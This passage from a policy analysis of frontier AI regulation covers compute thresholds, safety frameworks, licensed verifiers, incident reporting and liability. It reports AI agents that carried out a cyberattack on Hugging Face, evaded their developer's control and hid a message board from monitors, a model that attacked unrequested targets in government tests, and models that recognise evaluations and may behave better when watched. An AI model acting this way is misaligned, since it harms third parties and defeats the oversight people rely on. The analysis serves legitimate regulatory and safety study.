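Five of the six texts, and probably the sixth, need a way to identify the companies they cover before any harm occurs, and a definition of harm does not provide one. The US texts in the table use 10^26 operations, which President Biden's executive order on AI introduced as a reporting threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept the number.

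An operation here is one basic step of arithmetic during training. A common approximation is that each token of training text requires six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, training would take 32,000 chips three months. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost about $140 million.

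Computation has advantages as a test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An inspector can check it against records of chips and running time. A model can't lower it by deliberately performing badly, as it might in a test of dangerous abilities. In a 2024 paper defending compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using them as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then using later tests to decide what safeguards those models need.

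Wang and colleagues are more doubtful, and advise lawmakers to use technical measures sparingly and only after weighing the alternatives. They also found that an earlier version of the New York bill defined AI broadly enough to cover a system that only makes predictions, although its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly about generative models.

There is good evidence that classifying models by training computation puts some in the wrong category. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the model underlying its R1 system used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the US threshold and a third of the EU one. Yet when R1 came out in January 2025, it roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models on tests of mathematics and programming. Computation can also overstate a model's ability. The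 research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

Newsom's worry about specialised models has some support too. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other animals out of the training data, partly to make misuse harder. Someone could train a similar model without that precaution and stay far below 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act might exclude such a model anyway, because it covers only models designed for general output.

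Training computation also doesn't reflect how a company runs a model afterwards. The July attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents. A single copy of the same model working alone would have required the same amount of training but would probably have been much less dangerous.

### Revenue and spending floors

The US laws and bills also set revenue thresholds, mainly to spare small companies. California and New York reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Utah's HB 286 used the same computation threshold and nearly the same revenue threshold before it failed in the state senate in 2026, after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

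The FRONTIER Act has three levels, which it measures over the previous 36 months and across a developer's affiliated companies:

- Any developer that has trained a frontier model, or started to, has to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It also needs a published safety framework and a yearly audit.
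- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also accept continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

Saxena describes these obligations as depending on what a system can do, but the levels depend entirely on computation and money. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends tying coverage to spending, arguing that it limits the law to a handful of companies and leaves smaller innovators free to build.

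The levels leave a gap for well-funded companies with no revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $15 billion, spends it on a very capable model, and earns no revenue for three years. It would stay at the lowest level because the higher ones require both revenue and spending. It would still have to report a loss of control, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor. A legislature could close this gap by making either revenue or spending sufficient, though this would also cover a few research projects that pose little danger.

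### How the thresholds change

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will probably cover the wrong models as technology improves. Harmless models will eventually exceed the threshold as chips get cheaper, which is a reason to raise it, but better training methods are a reason to lower it because they allow dangerous models to stay below it.

The second effect has been large. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, after 27 months a developer could match a model at today's US threshold with a tenth of the computation, which is exactly the EU's threshold of 10^25.

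The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and set each at the level that best captures models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The review would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but the official would have to ask Congress to do that. The restriction would stop the agency from gradually extending its power to small companies, which may be why the sponsors chose it.

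In California, a state department recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides. An earlier federal bill also set the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have let the secretary of energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

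The EU's system is the most flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add other measures, such as benchmark scores. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk. This flexibility lets officials correct some of the errors that come from measuring risk by computation, but it leaves developers less certain whether the law will apply to them.

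### Four cases under the FRONTIER definition

The July attack on Hugging Face fits two of the bill's three causes, assuming the models involved had used more than 10^26 operations. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the bill's minimum. The definition concerns risk, so a regulator could still argue that agents able to do this could foreseeably do far worse. OpenAI might answer that its products have more safeguards than the test did. It is therefore doubtful whether the attack revealed a catastrophic risk.

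The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers the attack much more clearly. It includes loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum harm, and the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so its loss-of-control clause would not have applied in July.

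OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the bill would have required a report by 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. A regulator might argue that the reporting period began in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw the agents' message board. OpenAI could dispute that the attack was a loss of control, because the bill doesn't define the term and a definition as strict as Meta's would exclude it.

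A model that repeats publicly available weapons information is mostly outside the definition. If a user asks how a nerve agent affects the body and the model gives the same explanation as a textbook, the exclusion for public information applies. The assistance also does not meet the first cause, because it is publicly available.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from forty scientific papers into one working procedure, then helps the user find out why the first attempt failed. Every fact is public, but the procedure may not exist anywhere "in a substantially similar form". The troubleshooting is closer to what a skilled colleague provides than to published information. A court would probably find that the exclusion does not protect the developer, though the wording leaves room for argument.

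The exclusion does not cover information that is available only from other foundation models, so a developer cannot use an earlier model as an excuse. The weapons clause lacks this qualification and says only that the assistance must not be "publicly available". A developer could therefore claim that its model adds nothing illegal because a competitor's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks. The drafters could remove the doubt by repeating the qualification in the weapons clause.

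An extinction-level loss of control would kill far more than 50 people, and "evading control" describes its cause. The bill sets no upper limit on the harm it covers. It is less certain whether the risk would count as "foreseeable and material". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would surely make it material if a regulator accepted the estimate, but a developer that agreed with Huang could call the same danger speculation and leave it out of its safety framework. Whether the law covers Coxon's concern would then depend on who decides what is foreseeable, and on what evidence.

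The definition could apply to an AI takeover in which nobody died. If a system permanently seized control of banks and governments, the loss of property would far exceed $1 billion, and much of its conduct might amount to theft or extortion. The definition doesn't count humanity's loss of power over its own future, so this existential catastrophe would qualify because of the stolen property. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Officials could then examine one possible route to a takeover before any system had escaped.

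The statutory definitions do not cover the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and lowering the numerical thresholds would not change that. The process involves no single incident, and AI does not evade control when a ministry chooses to let it draft regulations. Lost jobs are neither injuries nor property damage in the ordinary sense.

The EU definition comes closer to covering a gradual loss of people's influence, since it mentions fundamental rights and effects on society as a whole. But it covers only risks that come specifically from the most advanced models, and people could also lose influence through thousands of cheap, ordinary ones. The earlier federal bill that Biometric Update describes would have included "serious erosions of civil liberties and competition" alongside loss of control and weapons. An official could use those words to investigate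 a company that had gained too much power through AI, but they would help much less if everyone had gradually lost power and no particular company had gained it.

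## How compliance is tested

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk and requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework describes which risks the company tests for, which results it treats as dangerous, and what it does about them. The law itself contains no list of dangerous capabilities and no test score that a model has to stay below.

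Suppose a legislature is worried about biological weapons. The developer chooses a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide someone with a basic biology degree through making a known virus, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards before going further, for instance filters that block the relevant answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Most of the detail an inspector needs is therefore in documents that companies write about themselves and can revise.

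### From if-then commitments to legal duties

Researchers call this kind of promise an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if it does. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction loses little by promising to act if one can. Most of the burden comes later, if a test shows that a model has that ability.

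Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Others joined later, and Stelling and colleagues count twelve signatories that published frameworks and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the agreement nor published a framework.

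The Seoul commitments had no legal force, but since January 2026 SB 53 has exposed the largest developers to fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover, including how the company uses its models internally, but not where the thresholds should be. This gives a careful lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, for example by promising tests "as appropriate" rather than every three months, because the company could hardly break the vaguer promise.

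The EU asks for more. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act by other means. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for others.

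For each specified risk, the company must write acceptance criteria for deciding whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. The criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin. The company chooses the tiers and could set them too high, but the European Commission's AI Office can at least compare a test result with a stated level.

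### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at the research group SaferAI, also scored the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored three of the areas, a second scored the fourth, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will".

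The table gives results for seven of the twelve companies. The last row combines the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
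| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score three times the median, so closing many of the gaps is not technically hard. The largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for AI risk in any detail, and seven companies gave internal auditors no role.

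Even the best analysis of risk is weaker. No company defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. That threshold is also far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in SB 53, so a disaster that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the statute but might not be severe under OpenAI's framework.

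Most companies described their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. They were even vaguer about safeguards, and none committed to a measurable level of protection against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to trick a model into answering a forbidden question. An inspector could therefore learn that a model had become dangerous and still have no figure for how effective its safeguards had to be.

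Companies can also leave out a danger they find too speculative. Cohere excluded models that act autonomously or copy themselves because it thought studies of how likely they were to cause harm used immature methods. That is a reasonable scientific criticism, but the exclusion leaves the framework without a test for much of what Coxon fears. Hardly any company described a way to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

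The scores are based on documents, and a company might have good internal procedures and poor paperwork, or the reverse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model) after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is much too high. Some companies rank differently elsewhere. AI Lab Watch, which assesses safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here. The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, but readers can easily confirm from the frameworks that the numbers are missing.

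### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI committed to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored this commitment at 50%, among the highest scores for a promise to stop, but noted that it did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. They also found that OpenAI had described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones.

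OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers these decisions.

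On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

The threshold had some effect, since work stopped and access is narrower than it would otherwise have been, but it is hard to tell how much, because OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would change the rules themselves. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged whether Astra met it, and decided which safeguards were good enough to continue. If California had objected to the release under SB 53, the dispute would probably have been about whether those safeguards were adequate, which the framework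 leaves OpenAI to decide.

Some outside evidence came later, on 28 September, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests show how much depends on the filters working, a figure the frameworks lack, but they do not measure the risk to ordinary users, who get the filters.

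### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in the third version of its policy, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues had scored the previous version, so the 34% does not reflect the change. They acknowledge that Anthropic explained its decision, which companies do not always do.

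A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. The case for dropping the pledge is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a rival with weaker safeguards. Even the older version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent protection, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Two companies with such clauses could each lower their safeguards in response to the other, until both were well below their original standards.

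SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires a developer to follow its current framework and to publish a reason within 30 days of a significant revision. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 that was less comprehensive than the policy containing the pledge, so it is not clear that the pledge was ever legally binding.

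A company can also undermine a numerical threshold by revising it. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests, and xAI dropped those limits from the final version it published in August. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it removed them because they were badly chosen or because its model had crossed them. To make self-written thresholds binding, a legislature could require companies to give notice before weakening one, or bar them from weakening it once they have begun training a model it covers.

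### The benefit test

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to set a public standard above the company's own. Under the public standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office calls this standard the benchmark for outside assessment.

The Act does not supply the probabilities and magnitudes this requires. They would enter through the licensing process. Applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they will use, and an under secretary of commerce must find every part of each plan adequate. One applicant might estimate expected damage by simulation, while another might check whether a model's agents can escape from a test environment and treat the benefits as obvious. If the under secretary approved both plans, the same model could pass under one and fail under the other. The under secretary must also set minimum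 requirements for assessments, which could reduce these differences.

Read literally, the Act's test has the odd effect of requiring fewer safeguards for more useful models. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected damage, and a filter costing $10 million would halve the damage. The model passes the test without the filter, because its benefits exceed the damage. A standard cost-benefit analysis would consider the filter separately and require it, since it prevents $5 billion in damage for $10 million.

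The answer also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. If the developer's previous model already provides $45 billion of the $50 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $5 billion, which is less than the expected damage. The Act does not specify whether to count the total benefits or only those the new model adds. Developers will have sales forecasts to support the larger figure.

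The Act also covers models that a company keeps to itself, and their benefits are even harder to assess. For the internal model behind most of the July attack, the benefits were what OpenAI's researchers would learn from it. An assessor could value that knowledge at almost nothing, or could count the medical discoveries that a later model might make.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and campaigns for it, defends leaving the method open. It argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should set one public standard and let competing organisations improve how they test for it. This is a good reason to keep test procedures out of the statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the acceptable level of risk, which is a political choice and does not become obsolete when a new model appears. In practice, verifiers would probably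 fall back on capability thresholds and required safeguards, because they can check those.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor examines whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while a licensed outside verifier examines whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. The distinction matters because a company can follow a poor framework perfectly. The roughly annual outside review in Anthropic's older policy, for example, covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

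Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the auditor visits once a year and gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports any significant departures from the framework, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

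The verifier works continuously and reports to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. If it finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days.

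A developer that refuses to hire a verifier, withholds records or misrepresents its response faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The listed penalties do not cover failing the benefit test or rejecting the verifier's advice. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. For less urgent dangers, the main pressures on the developer are publicity and whatever the under secretary's regulations add. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

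The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, whose first report could take another six months. That makes about two years, even if the first licence is issued as soon as the rules are written. By comparison, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months.

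Illinois has already passed SB 315, which includes an audit duty that SB 53 lacks, and in September 2026 California legislated on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Rules for auditors address a weakness in the Illinois approach, since a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. If Congress kept the more protective state laws, as Trahan's November outline proposes, someone would have to decide which laws those are, even when one requires a strict audit of a weak framework and another a loose audit of a strong one.

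### Technical standards

Legislators can have a statute refer to a technical standard that experts will write later, instead of specifying a test in the statute itself. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both do this by requiring a developer to describe how its framework incorporates recognised standards and best practices. If a standards body published a procedure for testing whether agents can leave their test environment, including how many attempts to make and which tools to provide, legislators would not have to vote again. The developer would have to explain how it used the procedure, though it could still report using very little of it.

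In the United States, most of this work is done by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models with the companies' agreement. NIST's general guide to managing AI risk, published in 2023, advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage risks but doesn't specify what result would count as failure. In January 2025, NIST issued a second draft of more specific guidance on the misuse of advanced models. Both documents are voluntary. The federal reviews of new frontier models that Trump established by executive order shortly before 4 June 2026 are also voluntary (Roll Call, 2026).

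A company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the European Commission is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. These standards are not mainly about frontier models, for which the Code of Practice is used until there is a recognised standard.

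The delay has a technical cause as well as a bureaucratic one. Engineers can standardise the strength of a steel beam because they agree on how to measure it and how beams fail, but researchers have no such agreement about loss of control. A committee could write a sound standard now for keeping logs or isolating test computers, but a standard for deciding that a model will not resist shutdown would give a false impression of certainty.

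### What companies must report

Incident reports can also supply details that lawmakers lacked when they wrote the rules. If several companies reported that AI agents had left messages for one another during tests, a regulator could require developers to block that channel, even if it hadn't predicted the problem. The usefulness of the reports depends largely on which events companies must report.

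| Text | What a developer would report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or stolen weights, if someone is hurt; some deception of the developer | 15 days | California's emergency services office |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The same events, but nobody has to be hurt | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Homeland Security Department |
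| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including major disruption of infrastructure and stolen weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. An exclusion for tests makes sense when a model misbehaves only inside the test, but the drafters could end it once an agent reaches an outside computer.

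SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have a narrower rule. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring is reportable if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking, not deception, so if agents deceived OpenAI's monitors to keep their message board, a regulator could argue that the exclusion does not apply.

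So far, mandatory reports have told the public almost nothing. California's first summary is due from January 2027, in anonymised and aggregated form, and the FRONTIER Act would not require a federal one until 2028. The public knows about the July incident from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers invited by OpenAI. Their accounts suggest that detection is a bigger problem than the reporting deadline. A company that overlooks the signs of an incident, as OpenAI did for weeks, cannot report it, however short the deadline. The FRONTIER Act would partly compensate by requiring large developers to send a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

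The number of reports will also be hard to interpret. A company may report forty incidents because its models are dangerous or because its monitoring is good, and one that reports two may not be monitoring for incidents. Regulators could compare companies more fairly if each also reported how many agent tasks it had run and what share of them it had monitored.

### Testers who depend on the companies

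Very few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked for, advised or hope to work for the companies that build one. SaferAI, for example, discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. Nothing suggests that this raised the score, and readers can check its published reasoning.

Critics of licensed verification fear that it will fail as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Verifiers would be in a weaker position, because only a handful of developers have enough revenue and spending to need a verifier. If there were five such developers, a verifier that lost one over an unfavourable report might lose a fifth of its market.

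The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show their independence from the industry. They could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored them. The under secretary could order another assessment to check a finding, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. But revocation may come only after a disaster, and the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over such a disaster. A more direct remedy would be for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already includes a fee on large developers to fund its register.

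### Tests that stop measuring the danger

Once a test score has legal consequences, developers have a reason to raise the score without making the model safer. A company could train a model that refuses the questions in a published test but still answers similar ones. Assessors can write new questions and keep them secret, but developers are entitled to know what the law requires. Driving examiners solve this problem by publishing the skills a driver needs but not the route. A regulator could likewise announce the ability it will test and the result that triggers safeguards, but keep the tasks confidential.

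Keeping test questions secret does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. More capable models may well do better.

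A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but the effect on the results could be large if it does. Suppose a model breaks out of its permitted computers in 5% of tasks, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, assessors will see it break out in only 1% of them, and it would pass under a law that set the limit at 2%.

Developers have some ways to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed parts of the model's internal activity linked to recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The method works only if researchers find the right activity, and an outside verifier would need deep access to the model to use it. Verifiers could also compare the rate of forbidden actions in evaluations with the rate in records of ordinary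 work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. If the rate is five times as high in ordinary work, the verifier should distrust the test result, even if both rates are below the legal limit.

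## What a court needs to assign liability

A verifier has to judge a model before it hurts anyone, whereas a court hearing a damages claim can examine a single accident with a known victim. Liability therefore appeals to politicians who don't want to write detailed rules in advance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But judges and legislators developed those laws for harm caused by people, and it is uncertain how well they cover an AI agent that nobody told to misbehave.

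### The four elements of negligence

Most accident claims in the United States rely on negligence, a body of state law that judges have built case by case. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, gets into a hospital's network and disables the system that records allergies. A patient then receives a drug she is allergic to and nearly dies.

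**Duty** is fairly easy for her to establish. A company whose activities create a risk of physical injury normally owes reasonable care to the people it might injure, even if it has never dealt with them. The hospital would have more trouble recovering lost income, because courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. A threat model helps by identifying who is likely to be hurt and how. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

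To prove a breach, the patient must show that the developer failed to do something a careful developer would have done. A threat model lists the points where someone could have interrupted the sequence, for example by cutting the test computers off from the internet. If an auditor had recommended that and the company had refused, she would have a strong case. Without a threat model, she may not know what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, the victim could take her case to a jury with less proof of what the developer did wrong.

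Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. Computer logs might establish the first part for the hospital, but this is much harder when a criminal uses a model. In the earlier example of criminal groups, AI raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 16 a year. Any one victim can show only a 6 in 16 chance, or 37.5%, that the attack succeeded because of AI. Civil courts require more than 50%, so without other evidence all 16 victims would lose, even though the model caused $120 million in damage. They would need more specific evidence, such as a chat record in which the model solved a problem that had stopped the gang.

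A developer might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the causal link. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to them. The bill became law and since January 2026 has barred defendants in California from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. In an example from another California Legislature analysis, a pedestrian hit by a navigation system that sped up would still have to show a flaw in its design or testing.

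Finally, the patient has to show damage that the law compensates, and her injury clearly qualifies. If a nurse had noticed the mistake in time, the patient would probably have no claim, no matter how alarming the agent's escape was. A near miss can therefore have no consequence under negligence law, even when it is the best available evidence of a larger danger.

### Whether a warning of extinction makes harm foreseeable

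A developer is not negligent for failing to prevent something that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The victim has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact chain of events. Her lawyer might therefore want to show the jury Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone.

If Anthropic were the defendant, the judge would probably admit the estimate, since US courts usually let a plaintiff use an employee's statement about his own area of work against his employer. It would show that the company knew people took the danger seriously. But it has little bearing on whether a particular agent would leave a particular test, or whether cutting off internet access would have stopped that agent. The company could also point out that the warning applies to every advanced model, so it gives no reason to choose one precaution over another.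 No court has ruled on this, but a general warning alone would probably not be enough to establish liability.

Amodei's September essay would be more useful to her, because he described how a large group of agents could spread across the internet and do enormous damage. His company would find it hard to claim afterwards that such harm was unforeseeable.

Test results and earlier incidents are better evidence still. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, so someone the agents injured in July could argue that the company had been on notice for weeks. Since OpenAI published its account, its competitors have been on notice too. The UK government's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task would be strong evidence against anyone who ran the model without its cyber filters.

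A company can't protect itself by avoiding tests, because courts also consider what a reasonable developer would have discovered. This standard still doesn't cover dangers that no existing test would reveal.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley objects to executives who predict "the end of the world, but don't blame us". He has a point, but if a general warning were enough to make a company liable, companies whose staff speak openly would be worse off in court than companies that make equally dangerous models and tell their employees to keep quiet.

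### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the defendant's activity caused her injury. The victims of the 16 cyberattacks would therefore face the same 37.5% problem. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. No US court has classified training AI models as abnormally dangerous.

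In July 2026 an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute (2026), published a model state bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm that their models cause, without requiring proof of negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The group argues that victims cannot prove their case because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices, and victims cannot see it.

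Strict liability also reduces how much a court has to specify, because the jury doesn't have to identify a missing precaution as it would in a negligence case. The developer pays for the harm no matter what precautions it took, so it has a reason to look for better ones that no lawyer has thought of, or to leave a risky model unreleased.

Product liability falls between the two. A federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2025, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). When a claim concerns a product's design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would have courts consider an AI model's human control mechanisms, safety and security protocols, and pre-release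 testing.

### The Hand formula and the judgment-proof problem

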